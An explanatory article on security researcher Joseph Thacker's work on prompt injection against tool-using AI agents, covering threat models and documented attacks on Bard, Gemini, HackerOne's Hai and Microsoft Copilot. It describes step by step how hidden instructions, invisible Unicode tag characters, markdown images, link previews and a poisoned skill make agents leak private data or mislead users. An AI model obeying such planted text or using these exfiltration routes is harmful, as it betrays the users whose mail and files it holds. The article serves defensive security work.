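# Joseph Thacker on the security risks of AI agents with tool access

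## Joseph Thacker's work and how tools make a language model a security risk

Joseph Thacker is a security researcher who writes and speaks about attacks on software built on language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He publishes under the name rez0. He works as a bug bounty hunter, paid by companies for reporting security flaws in their products, and co-hosts the Critical Thinking Bug Bounty Podcast. He was a principal AI engineer before he started hunting bounties full time in early 2025, so he also knows how these applications are built.

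Thacker's main subject is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act on an attacker's instructions. The problem is fairly mild when the model can only produce text. It becomes serious once the model can open web pages, search a mailbox or send a message, and much of his writing on AI since 2023 concerns how such tools increase the risk.

### Writing and talks

Thacker's *Prompt Injection Primer for Engineers* (*PIPE*), published in August 2023, gives software developers a list of questions for deciding whether a planned feature is at risk. A feature is at risk only if it combines untrusted input with a capability worth abusing. The primer covers only security, not bias or other ethical questions.

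Thacker then turned to agents, which are applications in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often several in a row. In February 2024, when most AI applications were still simple chatbots or search features, Thacker (2024) wrote *From Concept to Capability* for people who might start companies. He argued that capable assistants would need hardened sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), a way for agents to prove whom they act for, and modern interfaces to old systems. In April 2024 he told his newsletter readers about a TEDx talk on "hackbots", his word for AI systems that search for security holes. On May 8, in *The Three Categories of AI Agent Auth*, Thacker (2024) divided the login problem for agents by type of customer, and later that month he published an essay on AI risk in general.

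His longest work on the subject is a February 2025 guide, *How to Hack AI Agents and Applications*. Writing mainly for people who want to find and report these flaws, Thacker lists attack scenarios and defenses and explains who should fix what. The podcast covered similar topics in a 2025 series called "Vulnus ex Machina"; the second part, *Episode 123*, moves from prompt injection to the ordinary web flaws that an attacker can reach through a model's tools. Thacker published two short posts in late 2025. In one he named a technique he often uses, and in the other he changed his mind about what kind of problem prompt injection is.

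### How an agent reads and acts

The programmer Simon Willison thinks of agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Suppose an assistant can open web pages, search the user's mailbox and send email, and the user asks it to summarize a web page. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. At first, this contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model doesn't have the page's text yet, so it outputs a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to fetch the page. The software fetches the page and adds its text to the context, then the model runs again on the full context. It may now write the summary or make another tool call, and the loop continues until it outputs an answer.

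In the guide, Thacker describes much the same process for applications that search a company's documents. The system prompt, the retrieved content and the user's input all end up in what he calls a "mega prompt".

Now suppose the page's author has added a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to search the mailbox for login codes and email them to a certain address. The user can't see the line, but it enters the context like any other text. If the model responds with a mailbox search, the software runs it. The tool call doesn't show which sentence in the context led to it, and the user has permission to search that mailbox.

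In a model without tools, the same hidden line could do little more than spoil the summary and mislead the user, which is why Thacker rates the impact of injection on such a chatbot as very low. The user can lose an account to the same line if the model has access to a mailbox and a way to send data out.

A language model may follow commands that come from a web page because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas ordinary programs can keep them in separate places. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser maker Brave, the model cannot identify where each part of that stream came from. Developers try to mark the boundary by labeling each part of the context and adding rules such as "Ignore instructions in the content". Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, recommends both measures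 but warns that attackers can usually still get past them.

Research from 2026 suggests one reason the labels are weak. In "Prompt Injection as Role Confusion", Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how well models distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. Willison (2026) takes their results as confirmation that models can't do this reliably, and notes that the style of a passage seems to matter a great deal. If so, an attacker who imitates the style of a system prompt may gain some of its authority, however the text is labelled. This would fit Thacker's (2025) earlier observation, in *Metanarrative Prompt Injection*, that text addressing the AI directly, as though the writer knew its role in the application, often works as an instruction. He attributed the effect to a blurred line between user content and system instructions, but admitted that he wasn't sure why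 it works.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The hidden line on the web page is an example of indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves text where a model is likely to read it, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or an error log, without interacting with the application directly. The victim is usually the person using the assistant. Thacker uses the broader term "AI Comprehension Gaps" for mismatches between what a user sees and what a model takes from the same material. White text is a crude way to create such a gap. Certain invisible Unicode characters work better because a model can read them but a person can't see them.

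In direct injection, the attacker is the user. They might ask a company's support assistant for another customer's records and get them because the developer never limited what the assistant could look up.

Thacker's definition of prompt injection is looser than either of these, and it has changed over time. In the 2023 primer he described a technique in which malicious users manipulate a system's output with misleading input. By February 2025 he had shortened this to untrusted data entering an AI system, adding "That's it." By that definition, almost every chatbot has a prompt injection risk, because almost all of them accept unvetted input. This is a useful warning to developers who think their product is immune, but it is less useful as a description of an attack, because most untrusted text is harmless and the definition doesn't require that anything go wrong.

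The guide defines a jailbreak as an input that gets a model to produce output against the wishes or policy of the application's developer. Some jailbreaks work only in certain situations, while universal ones work in all situations and transferable ones work across models. Thacker regards jailbreaks as a flaw in the model, and tells bounty hunters not to expect payment for them unless a program specifically asks for them. Most companies build on a model somebody else trained, so although they can filter what users type, he thinks the underlying weakness isn't really theirs to solve.

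This is part of a larger scheme for dividing responsibility, which Thacker adapts from cloud computing. The model provider is like the company that rents out the servers, and the application developer is like the customer who builds on them. Providers are responsible for the model itself, and developers for nearly everything around it, including logins, access rights, tool calls and output filtering. Both are responsible for resistance to malicious input. A company such as OpenAI can be both provider and developer, since it trains models and also sells finished products.

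Thacker's scheme holds up better than his terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak", which overlap as he uses them. The guide's examples include a user who talks an automaker's chatbot into selling a truck for one dollar and another who gets nude pictures out of an image generator. Thacker labels both as prompt injection, but both also meet his definition of a jailbreak, since each user got output that the developer didn't want. A reader learns more from asking who the attacker is and which company could prevent the harm than from choosing between the two terms.

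### Is prompt injection itself the flaw?

In November 2025 Thacker reversed his earlier position that prompt injection is a vulnerability in its own right, to be reported and fixed. He now thinks that about 95% of the time it is only the delivery mechanism, and that the real flaw is whatever the application allows the model to do afterwards. The 95% is his estimate as a working bug hunter and isn't based on a count.

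Thacker says his reasons are partly commercial. Program managers had been closing separate reports as duplicates because each had "prompt injection" in it, even when the bugs needed different fixes, which cost him and his friends money. But his argument doesn't depend on his bounties. If injection may be unavoidable, a developer reduces the risk more by removing the dangerous capability than by writing more rules for the model.

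Thacker allows for exceptions, in which he would call the injection itself a vulnerability. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to those logs can add a line that makes the analyst overlook a real intrusion. The analyst has no excess permissions to remove, because its whole job is to judge the logs, and having a person check every entry would defeat the purpose of using it.

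Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied the next day. Miessler, a friend who had also given feedback on the 2023 primer, compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Security people have always called that a vulnerability because the database treats data as code, and Miessler sees the same flaw in language models. He also worries that if engineers accept the weakness as "just how these systems work", they may stop looking for designs that remove it, such as cryptographically signing instructions.

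Thacker and Miessler agree on most of the facts. Miessler accepts that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, and neither thinks a complete fix exists. But Miessler's comparison reveals a weakness in Thacker's guide, which uses SQL injection to explain how providers and developers share responsibility. In that case, the database vendor supplies parameterized queries, which keep data separate from commands, and the developer has to use them. Miessler points out that natural language has no equivalent. The provider therefore has no such tool to offer, which leaves the developer of an AI application in a worse position than the analogy implies. This strengthens Thacker's practical advice for anyone shipping a product today, whichever of them is right about the word.

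It also fits how the industry has begun to organize security work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) groups security practices into four layers: the model itself and, outside it, the guardrails and architecture, the harness (roughly, the code that runs the loop) and the tools.

### His position on AI risk

Thacker applies the same reasoning to AI risk as a whole. He wrote *Defining Real AI Risks* in May 2024 in response to the departure of OpenAI's alignment team and to the people who mocked the worry it caused. He argued that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the investor Marc Andreessen were judging the language model alone and overlooking what it can do once someone connects it to other code and tools. In his view, a model by itself can't cause a catastrophe, but an application that people direct and equip with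 powerful tools might do large-scale harm. He describes generative AI as a form of leverage, available to bad actors as well as everyone else.

Thacker described himself as "e/acc for the most part", referring to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster AI development, and he opposed a pause. He didn't find it plausible that an AI system would wipe out millions or billions of people, even within 10 to 15 years. He was more concerned about hostile states or terrorists using hackbots, and about AI in places like emergency dispatch, where an injected instruction or an ordinary error could kill someone.

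The discussion of extinction is the least developed part of the essay. Thacker considers an AI that becomes conscious and turns on humanity, and the thought experiment about a machine that uses up all resources in pursuit of a trivial goal, but dismisses both in a sentence. He then grants a "non-zero chance" that researchers will find a way for a model to improve itself in a loop, and says it would be very hard to guess what happened next. This fits poorly with his forecast of 10 to 15 safe years. He also suggests that work on alignment may be somewhat pointless, because freely available models will match the best closed ones and anyone can remove the safeguards from the free models.

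Thacker's worry about hackbots has proved justified, partly through his own work. He and JD, a full-time cardiologist who hacks as xssdoctor, built one that they credit with 126 findings in the first half of 2026, 88 of them rated high or critical. They count 112 as confirmed, but that figure includes reports still under review. JD writes that about 80% of the bot's early findings were false, and that a second bot assigned to disprove them reduced this to about 60%. Even so, two people, one of them with another career, found serious vulnerabilities at large companies.

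In July 2026 Thacker proposed that the US government pay researchers who find serious flaws in hospitals, water systems and other critical infrastructure. He wanted this done before open-source models become good at finding such flaws, so he evidently thinks even a temporary lead by closed models is worth using. The 2024 essay gave such leads less weight.

Some of his language has also become stronger. After he and a fellow researcher, Joel (teknogeek), found that anyone with a Google account could read children's conversations with an AI toy, he wrote in January 2026 that a model with actual control of something in the home was "even more terrifying than anything else that has existed yet". He has not used such language about extinction. He does not return to that question in any of his ten blog posts from late January to August 2026, and the 10-to-15-year estimate dates from a time when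 his hackbot would not have worked.

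## His threat model: untrusted input and what the agent can do with it

In the primer, Thacker says a security risk requires both untrusted input and "impactful functionality", meaning access to data the attacker shouldn't see or the power to change something. A script that can delete accounts is safe from injection if it reads only text its own developers wrote.

In a short note, he makes an exception for deception, which needs only untrusted input because an attacker who controls what the model tells the user doesn't need a tool. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, its January 2026 study of browsers with built-in agents. Its researchers wrote a document that made an agent claim Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The document also contained an instruction to describe it as a text about butterflies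 if the user asked for a summary.

### The primer's questions, applied to an email assistant

The rest of the primer's test is a list of questions about the planned feature. One such feature might be an assistant that can read a user's mailbox, open web pages and display images in its answers, but can't send email.

**Who can use it?** Thacker separates administrators, other employees and ordinary users, since each wider group adds people who might type an attack themselves. Each mailbox here has one user, who has no reason to attack it, but outsiders still can. Three months before the primer, Thacker (2023) explained in *Prompt Injection POC* that injected instructions can sit on a web page until somebody's private assistant reads them. He imagined a shady advertiser putting them in ads that run on millions of pages.

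**Does it take in external content?** The primer defines external content as anything the user didn't enter directly, including error logs and fields such as another user's address. The assistant takes in emails and web pages, so anyone who knows the user's email address can get text into the model's input.

Thacker asks whose data the agent holds. If it holds only the current user's, he lists a single risk, that faulty access checks will let the user see other people's data. That is the wrong risk to focus on for an email assistant, where the attacker wants the user's own mail. Thacker does include emails in his general list of sensitive data, but this question works best when the attacker is the user.

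**Can it change state?** It may be able to by browsing, even though it can't send or delete anything. Trail of Bits put a login link on a web page and asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent opened the link and silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled. An assistant that browses with the user's own session could do the same.

The agent can make outside requests in two ways. Opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and displaying an image makes the user's browser send one. In both cases, the web address can contain stolen text.

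**Can it reach internal data?** Thacker asks whether the developer trained the model on internal-only material or gave it a way to look that material up. Neither is true of a personal assistant, but if a company version also searched internal documents, a stranger could use an email to target those documents too.

The assistant therefore meets both conditions. An attacker can email it an instruction to find a login code and put the code in a web address. Removing one capability at a time shows which capabilities each harm depends on.

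| Capability removed | Harm that disappears | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Image display | Mail leaks when an answer appears on screen | Make the assistant open an address containing the code |
| Web browsing | Mail leaks through page requests; web pages no longer carry instructions in | Leak the code through an image |
| Image display and browsing | Mail leaks without any action by the user | Falsify a summary, or show a link that leaks the code if the user clicks it |
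| Mailbox access | Theft of mail | Plant instructions on a web page and steal what the user typed into the chat |
| Mail and pages from strangers | Most indirect injection | Take over the account of someone the user trusts |

It is hard to be sure that every way for an agent to leak data is blocked. Trail of Bits got data out of agentic browsers by having them look up made-up subdomains of permitted sites. It also had agents search Google for the stolen data together with rare terms, which a website's owner can monitor. Removing an agent's browser but keeping its web search may therefore do little to prevent leaks.

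Letting the assistant send email would give an attacker another way to leak data, and would also let them write to the user's contacts in the user's name. Thacker uses a similar email application in his November 2025 post, where data leaks through an image, a sent email and a page request. The three malicious emails are almost the same, but he counts three bugs because the developer has to block each route separately.

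### Likelihood and impact

In the 2025 guide, Thacker adds two scales for how likely untrusted data is to get into an application and how much damage it could do there. A chatbot without tools is very low on both, and an attack on it would have to start with the user pasting in hostile text. For an application that reads server logs and opens tickets for engineers, he rates the likelihood as low, because an attacker has to trigger an error that contains the malicious text, but the impact as high, because the attacker can then create tickets inside the company.

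The likelihood rating for the log reader seems too low. On many public websites, an attacker can cause an error just by requesting a page that doesn't exist, and can do it repeatedly. "Low" may describe how often hostile text turns up on an ordinary day, but it is a poor estimate of the likelihood once an attacker has chosen this target.

A new tool can move an application along one or both scales. For the email assistant, displaying images raises only the impact, because it provides a way to send data out. Browsing raises both, because web pages can contain instructions and the requests for them can include private data. The mailbox also raises both, because it holds the secrets and accepts messages from anyone.

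These ratings are hard to reconcile with the guide's definition of prompt injection as any untrusted data entering an AI system. That definition covers even a customer's question about opening hours, so injection should be close to certain in a public chatbot. But Thacker calls it very unlikely in a chatbot without tools, evidently because he is now counting only malicious text. The definition also makes prompt injection identical to the primer's condition of untrusted input, which makes the term redundant.

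Thacker's earlier definition, from May 2023, didn't have this problem. It required a malicious command that causes the model to do something undesired. But a definition limited to commands can be too narrow. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rehberger gets the agent to download and unpack an archive, then run code that loads a standard Python module. Loading that module also runs a file from the archive without the agent detecting it. The harmful file is ordinary code and doesn't need to contain any instruction to the model.

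A better definition would be untrusted data that makes the system act against the wishes of the person it serves. This covers Rehberger's file and the hidden line in an email, but not the question about opening hours.

### Flaw or delivery mechanism

The guide also separates cases in which injection is itself the vulnerability from cases in which it is only a way to exploit an ordinary web flaw. In an example of the second kind, a browsing tool runs on a cloud server, which can often reach an internal address that supplies credentials and that outsiders can't reach. An attacker tells the model to open that address and report what it finds. The developer can stop this by blocking internal addresses, even if the model still follows the attacker's instruction.

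As an example of prompt injection being the flaw itself, Thacker describes a website that hides instructions for AI shopping assistants to ignore other products and recommend only its own brand. Every tool works as the developer intended, and there is no address to block. He offers ways to reduce the problem but no complete fix.

Thacker doesn't apply the distinction consistently. The guide includes the credentials attack in its table of cases where injection is itself the vulnerability, although the fix listed beside it doesn't involve the model. In the primer, Thacker had put the same attack under traditional web vulnerabilities.

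In November 2025, Thacker held that injection is "almost never the root cause", so he would classify many of the guide's examples differently. One is a web page containing instructions for an agent to take a harmful action with another tool, which the guide treats as prompt injection with no fix. On his later view, the bug is that the agent can take the action without asking.

The shopping assistant probably belongs with the AI security analyst, his exception to that view. Both resemble the primer's exception for deception, because someone relies on the model's judgment and an attacker only has to corrupt it. Asking whether any harm would remain if the model had no tools is a more useful test for developers than his estimate of 95%. If some harm would remain, removing permissions won't be enough.

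Companies sometimes fix these flaws the way Thacker would but label them differently. In 2026 Microsoft assigned an official vulnerability number to an indirect prompt injection in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. SC Media reported that the firm that coordinated the disclosure called the assignment highly unusual. Microsoft's patch closed one route for data to leave but didn't fix the underlying weakness.

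### The confused deputy

The email assistant's problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

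Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He saw no mistake in the code that wrote the output. Checking for forbidden names didn't help much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. He wanted programs to use capabilities instead, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they didn't have.

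The email assistant, a model with tools, is like the compiler. Its access to the mailbox is like the compiler's permission to write in the directory, and the attacker's email is like the file name. The assistant uses its access on behalf of an attacker who can't open the mailbox.

Hardy's attacker ran the compiler and misused its operators' authority, whereas the attacker here never uses the assistant directly and misuses its user's authority. Limiting the compiler to the rights of the person running it would have protected the billing file. Thacker's shared authorization rule likewise limits the assistant to its user's rights, but this doesn't protect the mailbox, because the user is allowed to read it.

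Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply to a model than to a compiler, which can keep the user's file separate from its own. A model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text, so someone would have to attach the right authority to each tool call from outside the model.

Thacker describes this pattern but doesn't use Hardy's name for it in the primer, the guide or the November 2025 post. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) does use the term, applying it to a Meta support assistant that attackers could use to steal accounts. It warns that the same weakness in an AI sales agent could lead to a misdirected refund or an overridden price, each through an operation the agent was allowed to perform.

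### Who has to prevent the harm

Thacker's guide assigns nearly all of the email assistant's problems to its developer, who decides whether the assistant displays images and which addresses it can open. The model's provider may filter out invisible characters. Users are expected only to use the application responsibly, follow their employer's rules and report flaws, not to resist attacks.

This works for a finished product that one company designed, but less well when users assemble the agent themselves. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. An email tool and a browsing tool may each be reasonable on their own, but a user who connects both to one assistant makes the design decision that Thacker assigns to the developer, usually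 without knowing it.

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among more parties than Thacker does, including the companies that supply tools and those that host the services an agent contacts. Thacker doesn't list either group separately, although a flaw in a tool can affect every agent that uses it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta, published in June 2025, consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data to an attacker. Thacker's primer covers the same three elements, but its summary of impactful functionality mentions only data access and state-changing actions, and outside requests appear later as one question among several. Willison's version makes it clearer that a developer can prevent data theft by blocking external communication, even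 if the agent still reads both private mail and messages from strangers.

That November, Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only data theft. If the email assistant could delete messages but not send anything out, it would pass his test, but a stranger's email could still make it delete everything in the mailbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025 and partly inspired by the trifecta, covers that case. It lists three properties, all of which the assistant that deletes mail has: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

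Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without such access could only change things in a place like a sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the developer has to judge correctly which systems matter.

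Thacker's primer still covers two problems that the other tests can miss. One is deception. An assistant that reads mail but can't change or send anything passes both tests, but an attacker can falsify its summaries. Meta says its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers.

The other is a hostile user. Suppose a support chatbot holds every customer's records and can only answer questions. An attacker using it could get other customers' records in its replies. A developer who asks Thacker's question about whose data the feature holds would notice this risk immediately. The chatbot takes untrusted input and has private data, but it doesn't seem to have an outside channel, so a developer applying the trifecta or Meta's rule would notice the risk only by counting an ordinary reply as external communication.

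Almost every useful agent meets the primer's two conditions, and the primer gives no rule for which combinations a developer can accept. Thacker had come closer to one in May 2023, when he advised developers that, until good protection existed, they should not combine web search or scraping with tools that have sensitive access or can take sensitive actions. This advice came two years before the trifecta and is stricter than Meta's rule, because it would forbid an agent that reads both the web and private mail even if the agent could not send data out.

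### What the questions leave out

A developer can use any of these checklists to trace how a stranger's email might reach a login code, and to check whether removing a tool closes one of those routes. The developer can't use them to estimate how often an attack succeeds along a route that stays open. Thacker's likelihood scale doesn't help with this either, since it covers whether hostile text gets in, not whether the model acts on it.

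The success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Willison reports on an October 2025 study in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of the defenses, attack success rates were originally reported as near zero, but they rose above 90% for most when attackers could keep adjusting their attempts. The answers to the primer's questions about the email assistant would be the same at either rate.

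## Attacks shown on real products: how private data gets out

In September 2023 Google connected its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Within 24 hours Thacker, Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake had shown that a stranger's document could make Bard send part of a user's conversation to an attacker, according to Singh's article for the bug bounty company HackerOne, *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*. Rehberger published the details in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* and thanked the other two for brainstorming and collaborating with him, but he doesn't say who worked out which step.

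### The shared document

Rehberger first asked Bard to summarize some of his old YouTube videos, in which he had planted instructions for AI systems. Bard followed them, and then followed instructions in a Google Doc too. Documents are a good way to reach a victim because an attacker can share one with somebody who never asked for it.

He used a markdown image to get data out. Markdown is a way of formatting text with ordinary punctuation, which Bard's website converted into elements such as links and pictures. The code for a picture includes a web address, so Bard could write private text into that address, and the browser would send the text out when it loaded the picture.

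The finished attack had five steps:

1. The user chats with Bard, then brings the attacker's document into the conversation.
2. Bard reads the document, which poses as a notice from a legal department and asks for an image address containing the start of the conversation.
3. Bard writes an answer that includes the image code, with the first 20 words of the conversation in the address.
4. The browser displays the answer and requests the image, without a click.
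5. A small program at that address copies the words into a Google Doc that the attacker can read.

At first the browser blocked step 4 because of the content security policy on Google's site, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The list didn't include Rehberger's server, but it did include every address ending in google.com or googleusercontent.com. Outsiders can run code on those domains through Google Apps Script, a service for writing small programs that work with Google's office products. Rehberger used it to write a program that logged any text sent with a request, and found a setting that let the program accept requests without a login.

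The browser enforced the policy correctly, because the image address was on a Google domain. Google had wrongly assumed that it controlled everything on its domains.

Rehberger reported the attack on September 19, 2023. He wanted to present it at a conference, so he asked about progress on October 19, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Google hadn't changed the content security policy, and Bard still displayed images. Rehberger suspected that Google now filtered out attempts to put data into image addresses.

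Rehberger's write-up is good evidence that the attack worked on Bard that September, but weaker evidence of how reliably it worked. He doesn't report how often the final version succeeded. He joked at the end of the document that the wording had taken ten tries, and he had to include worked examples, which other chatbots hadn't needed.

### The email version and an ordinary access flaw

Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, Thacker's podcast co-host, found a similar leak in Bard at about the same time. All three were competing in a Google bug bounty event for AI products, and Thacker messaged them about Bard's new access to Gmail and Drive 20 minutes after Google announced it. Carta (2024) says in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* that he and Gardner reached the same idea as Rehberger's group without communicating with them.

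Carta and Gardner also ran into the content security policy, but found a different way past it. Google Cloud customers can rent servers with addresses under googleusercontent.com, so the two researchers set one up to receive the data. Bard refused any request that mentioned the domain, apparently because of a filter. Gardner knew of a google.com address that redirects visitors elsewhere, and they used it with a disguised version of their server's address. Bard then copied the text of the latest email in the inbox into an image address, and the browser sent it to their server.

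Google paid $20,000 for the report, plus $1,337 for the event's third "coolest bug". But Carta published a prompt that he and Gardner had typed into Bard themselves. It shows that Bard could send out a private email, which is more sensitive than 20 words of chat, but it doesn't show that a stranger could make Bard do so. Rehberger's exploit did use a document containing a stranger's instructions, and Carta acknowledges that it went further. A document with instructions to steal email would probably have worked too, although neither write-up demonstrates one.

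Earlier in the event, Thacker had found a different flaw in Bard that needed no prompt injection. Bard could describe pictures users uploaded. Each upload had a file path, which the browser included in its request to Bard. Thacker uploaded a picture from one account, copied its path, and put it into a request from a second account. Bard described the first account's picture. Because Bard could also read text in images, the flaw could have exposed the contents of a photographed letter or a screenshot of someone's email.

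This was an ordinary access-control error. The server didn't check whether the person requesting a file was allowed to see it. Google could fix it by adding that check, regardless of how easily Bard followed hidden instructions. The published steps start with a file path copied from the first user's own traffic, so an attacker would also have needed a way to learn or guess another user's path.

Thacker won the event, Carta came second and Gardner third, and together they earned $50,000. At least $7,000 of that was for problems in Google Cloud's console unrelated to a model's behavior, so the total is a poor guide to what prompt injection is worth.

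### What Gemini's code tool exposed

Carta and Gardner returned for Google's 2024 event and examined a Gemini feature that ran Python code in a sandbox. The finding is theirs. In *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*, Carta (2025) mentions Thacker only as a teammate from the year before.

The sandbox blocked all their attempts to connect to the outside. But users could edit the code before running it and read whatever it printed. The two men listed the files in the sandbox and found a 579-megabyte program, which they printed in pieces of about 10 megabytes and reassembled on their own computer. It contained some of Google's internal source code. Google's security team had already cleared that code for exposure, but the program also contained internal definition files that the team hadn't meant to include. Some described the categories Google uses to classify user data,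 and others concerned its security systems. An automated step in Google's build process had added them unnecessarily.

No user data leaked and nobody escaped from the sandbox, so the title's claim about source code is less serious than it sounds. Google does, however, regard the definition files as highly confidential. To prevent the leak, Google needed to keep those files out of the sandbox. Blocking the network couldn't have stopped it, because the attackers were the users and could read the output on their own screens.

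They also tried injecting instructions into the step where Gemini plans its work, hoping to get a sandbox with access to services such as Google Flights. This occasionally appeared to work, but they couldn't reproduce it consistently. Google's engineers then found that the internal function the researchers most wanted to reach wasn't available from there.

### Links, previews and outgoing messages

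In his 2025 guide, Thacker tells bounty hunters to try an ordinary link with the private data in its address if an application doesn't display images. This is less reliable because the user has to click the link, but an attacker can make it look like a source or a login page.

Many chat programs fetch a link as soon as it appears in a message to show the page's title or picture, which Thacker calls "unfurling". If an agent posts a link containing private data, the preview request delivers the data even if nobody clicks the link. The chat program makes that request, so a content security policy on the assistant's own website may not stop it. Thacker advises against previewing untrusted links.

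An attacker doesn't need any of these methods if the agent can send email. In an example from Thacker that Singh quotes, a model reads and replies to email, and its reply to an attacker's message can contain the stolen data.

The guide also covers AI tools that run in a text terminal. Some terminals treat certain invisible codes in a program's output as commands, and an attacker can use these codes to make the computer look up a domain name containing stolen text. Developers can prevent this by converting the codes into harmless text before displaying them.

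### Invisible text

The instructions in Rehberger's Google Doc were visible, so a victim who read the document would probably have become suspicious. Attackers can hide instructions by writing them in Unicode tag characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tags" that duplicate the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. They were originally for marking the language of a text, and some now form part of emoji. Most programs don't display them, but many language models can read them.

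Riley Goodside discovered in January 2024 that this made invisible prompt injection possible. In his demonstration, pasting harmless-looking text into ChatGPT made it generate an image. A few days later, Rehberger credited Goodside with the discovery in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* and recommended a Python script and analysis by Thacker. Thacker also built a public web page, the Invisible Prompt Injection Playground, that converts ordinary text into tag characters and back.

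Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates the effect with a file that seems to contain only a pair of square brackets but has 12 tag characters between them, spelling "Language Log". The post quotes Thacker telling Ars Technica that such text can be "completely invisible in all browsers". That isn't quite right, since several readers saw garbled letters in the file. One of them explained that some browsers had guessed the wrong text encoding. The trick is therefore reliable only where the attacker knows how the victim's software will handle the text.

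Models can write tag characters as well as read them. For example, an attacker can have a model hide a password in an innocent-looking link, so that the user clicks the link without noticing the password. Rehberger used hidden text in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft had mitigated the attack by August 2024. He also warned that people asked to approve an agent's action may approve text they can't fully see. Invisible text only conceals the data, so the attacker still needs a link, an image or some other way to get it out.

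Thacker and a researcher called Hacktus used the same technique on HackerOne in February 2024. They hid instructions in a bug report, and the company's AI assistant, Hai, recommended a higher severity than the bug deserved. According to Croft's *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*, HackerOne responded by removing tag characters before Hai reads a report and adding a warning to Hai's instructions. It paid the two researchers $2,500. No data left the system, so this is an example of deception, which Thacker's primer treats as a separate risk.

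Croft also credits Thacker with a 2025 demonstration that used hidden characters in a PDF to instruct an accounts-payable bot to approve a payment. Croft doesn't name the product or link the claim to a report, and the article is an advertisement for a contest, so this is weaker evidence than the HackerOne case.

A related technique hides data in an emoji. Paul Butler showed in February 2025 that a string of invisible characters after an emoji can encode any message, one character per byte. Croft takes this to mean that models can read the message, but Thacker says only that some reasoning models can sometimes decode it. Thacker made a public tool for this method too, and notes that an attacker could use it to fill a web page with so many hidden characters that a model can't process the page.

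The contest that Croft was advertising is run by Gray Swan, a company that pays people to find ways of attacking AI systems. Thacker helped design one week of it, with four tasks that all involved hidden text:

| Difficulty | What the contestant had to make the AI do |
|---|---|
| Easy | Claim on social media that vaccines cause autism |
| Medium | Give discriminatory fashion advice in a conversation that others could view |
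| Hard | Disparage a competitor's smartwatch after reading a poisoned review |
| Harder | Write an angry resignation letter for an office worker after reading an email |

None of the tasks involves stealing data. Croft's announcement gives no success rates, so it shows which kinds of harm Thacker and Gray Swan thought worth testing, but not how often hidden text works.

### Microsoft's Copilot products

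Three years later, researchers were still finding leaks like the one in Bard. Many of the best-documented are in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. In June 2025 a team at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, which let an attacker steal data from Copilot by sending an employee an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team claimed this was the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, since Rehberger had already used the term for the way Bard loaded images.

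In May 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an agent can leak data through a message to its own user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes Cowork, an agent that works across Outlook, Teams and a company's stored files with the user's permissions. Microsoft wrote in its documentation that Cowork asks before sending an email or posting in Teams, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user.

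The attack began with a skill, a file of instructions that the agent follows to do a task. People often download skills from the internet. PromptArmor put five malicious lines in an 81-line skill and asked Cowork for a summary of the week's work. The agent collected download links for recent files, then sent the user a Teams message containing images with those links in their addresses. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. Anyone with such a link could download the file without logging in.

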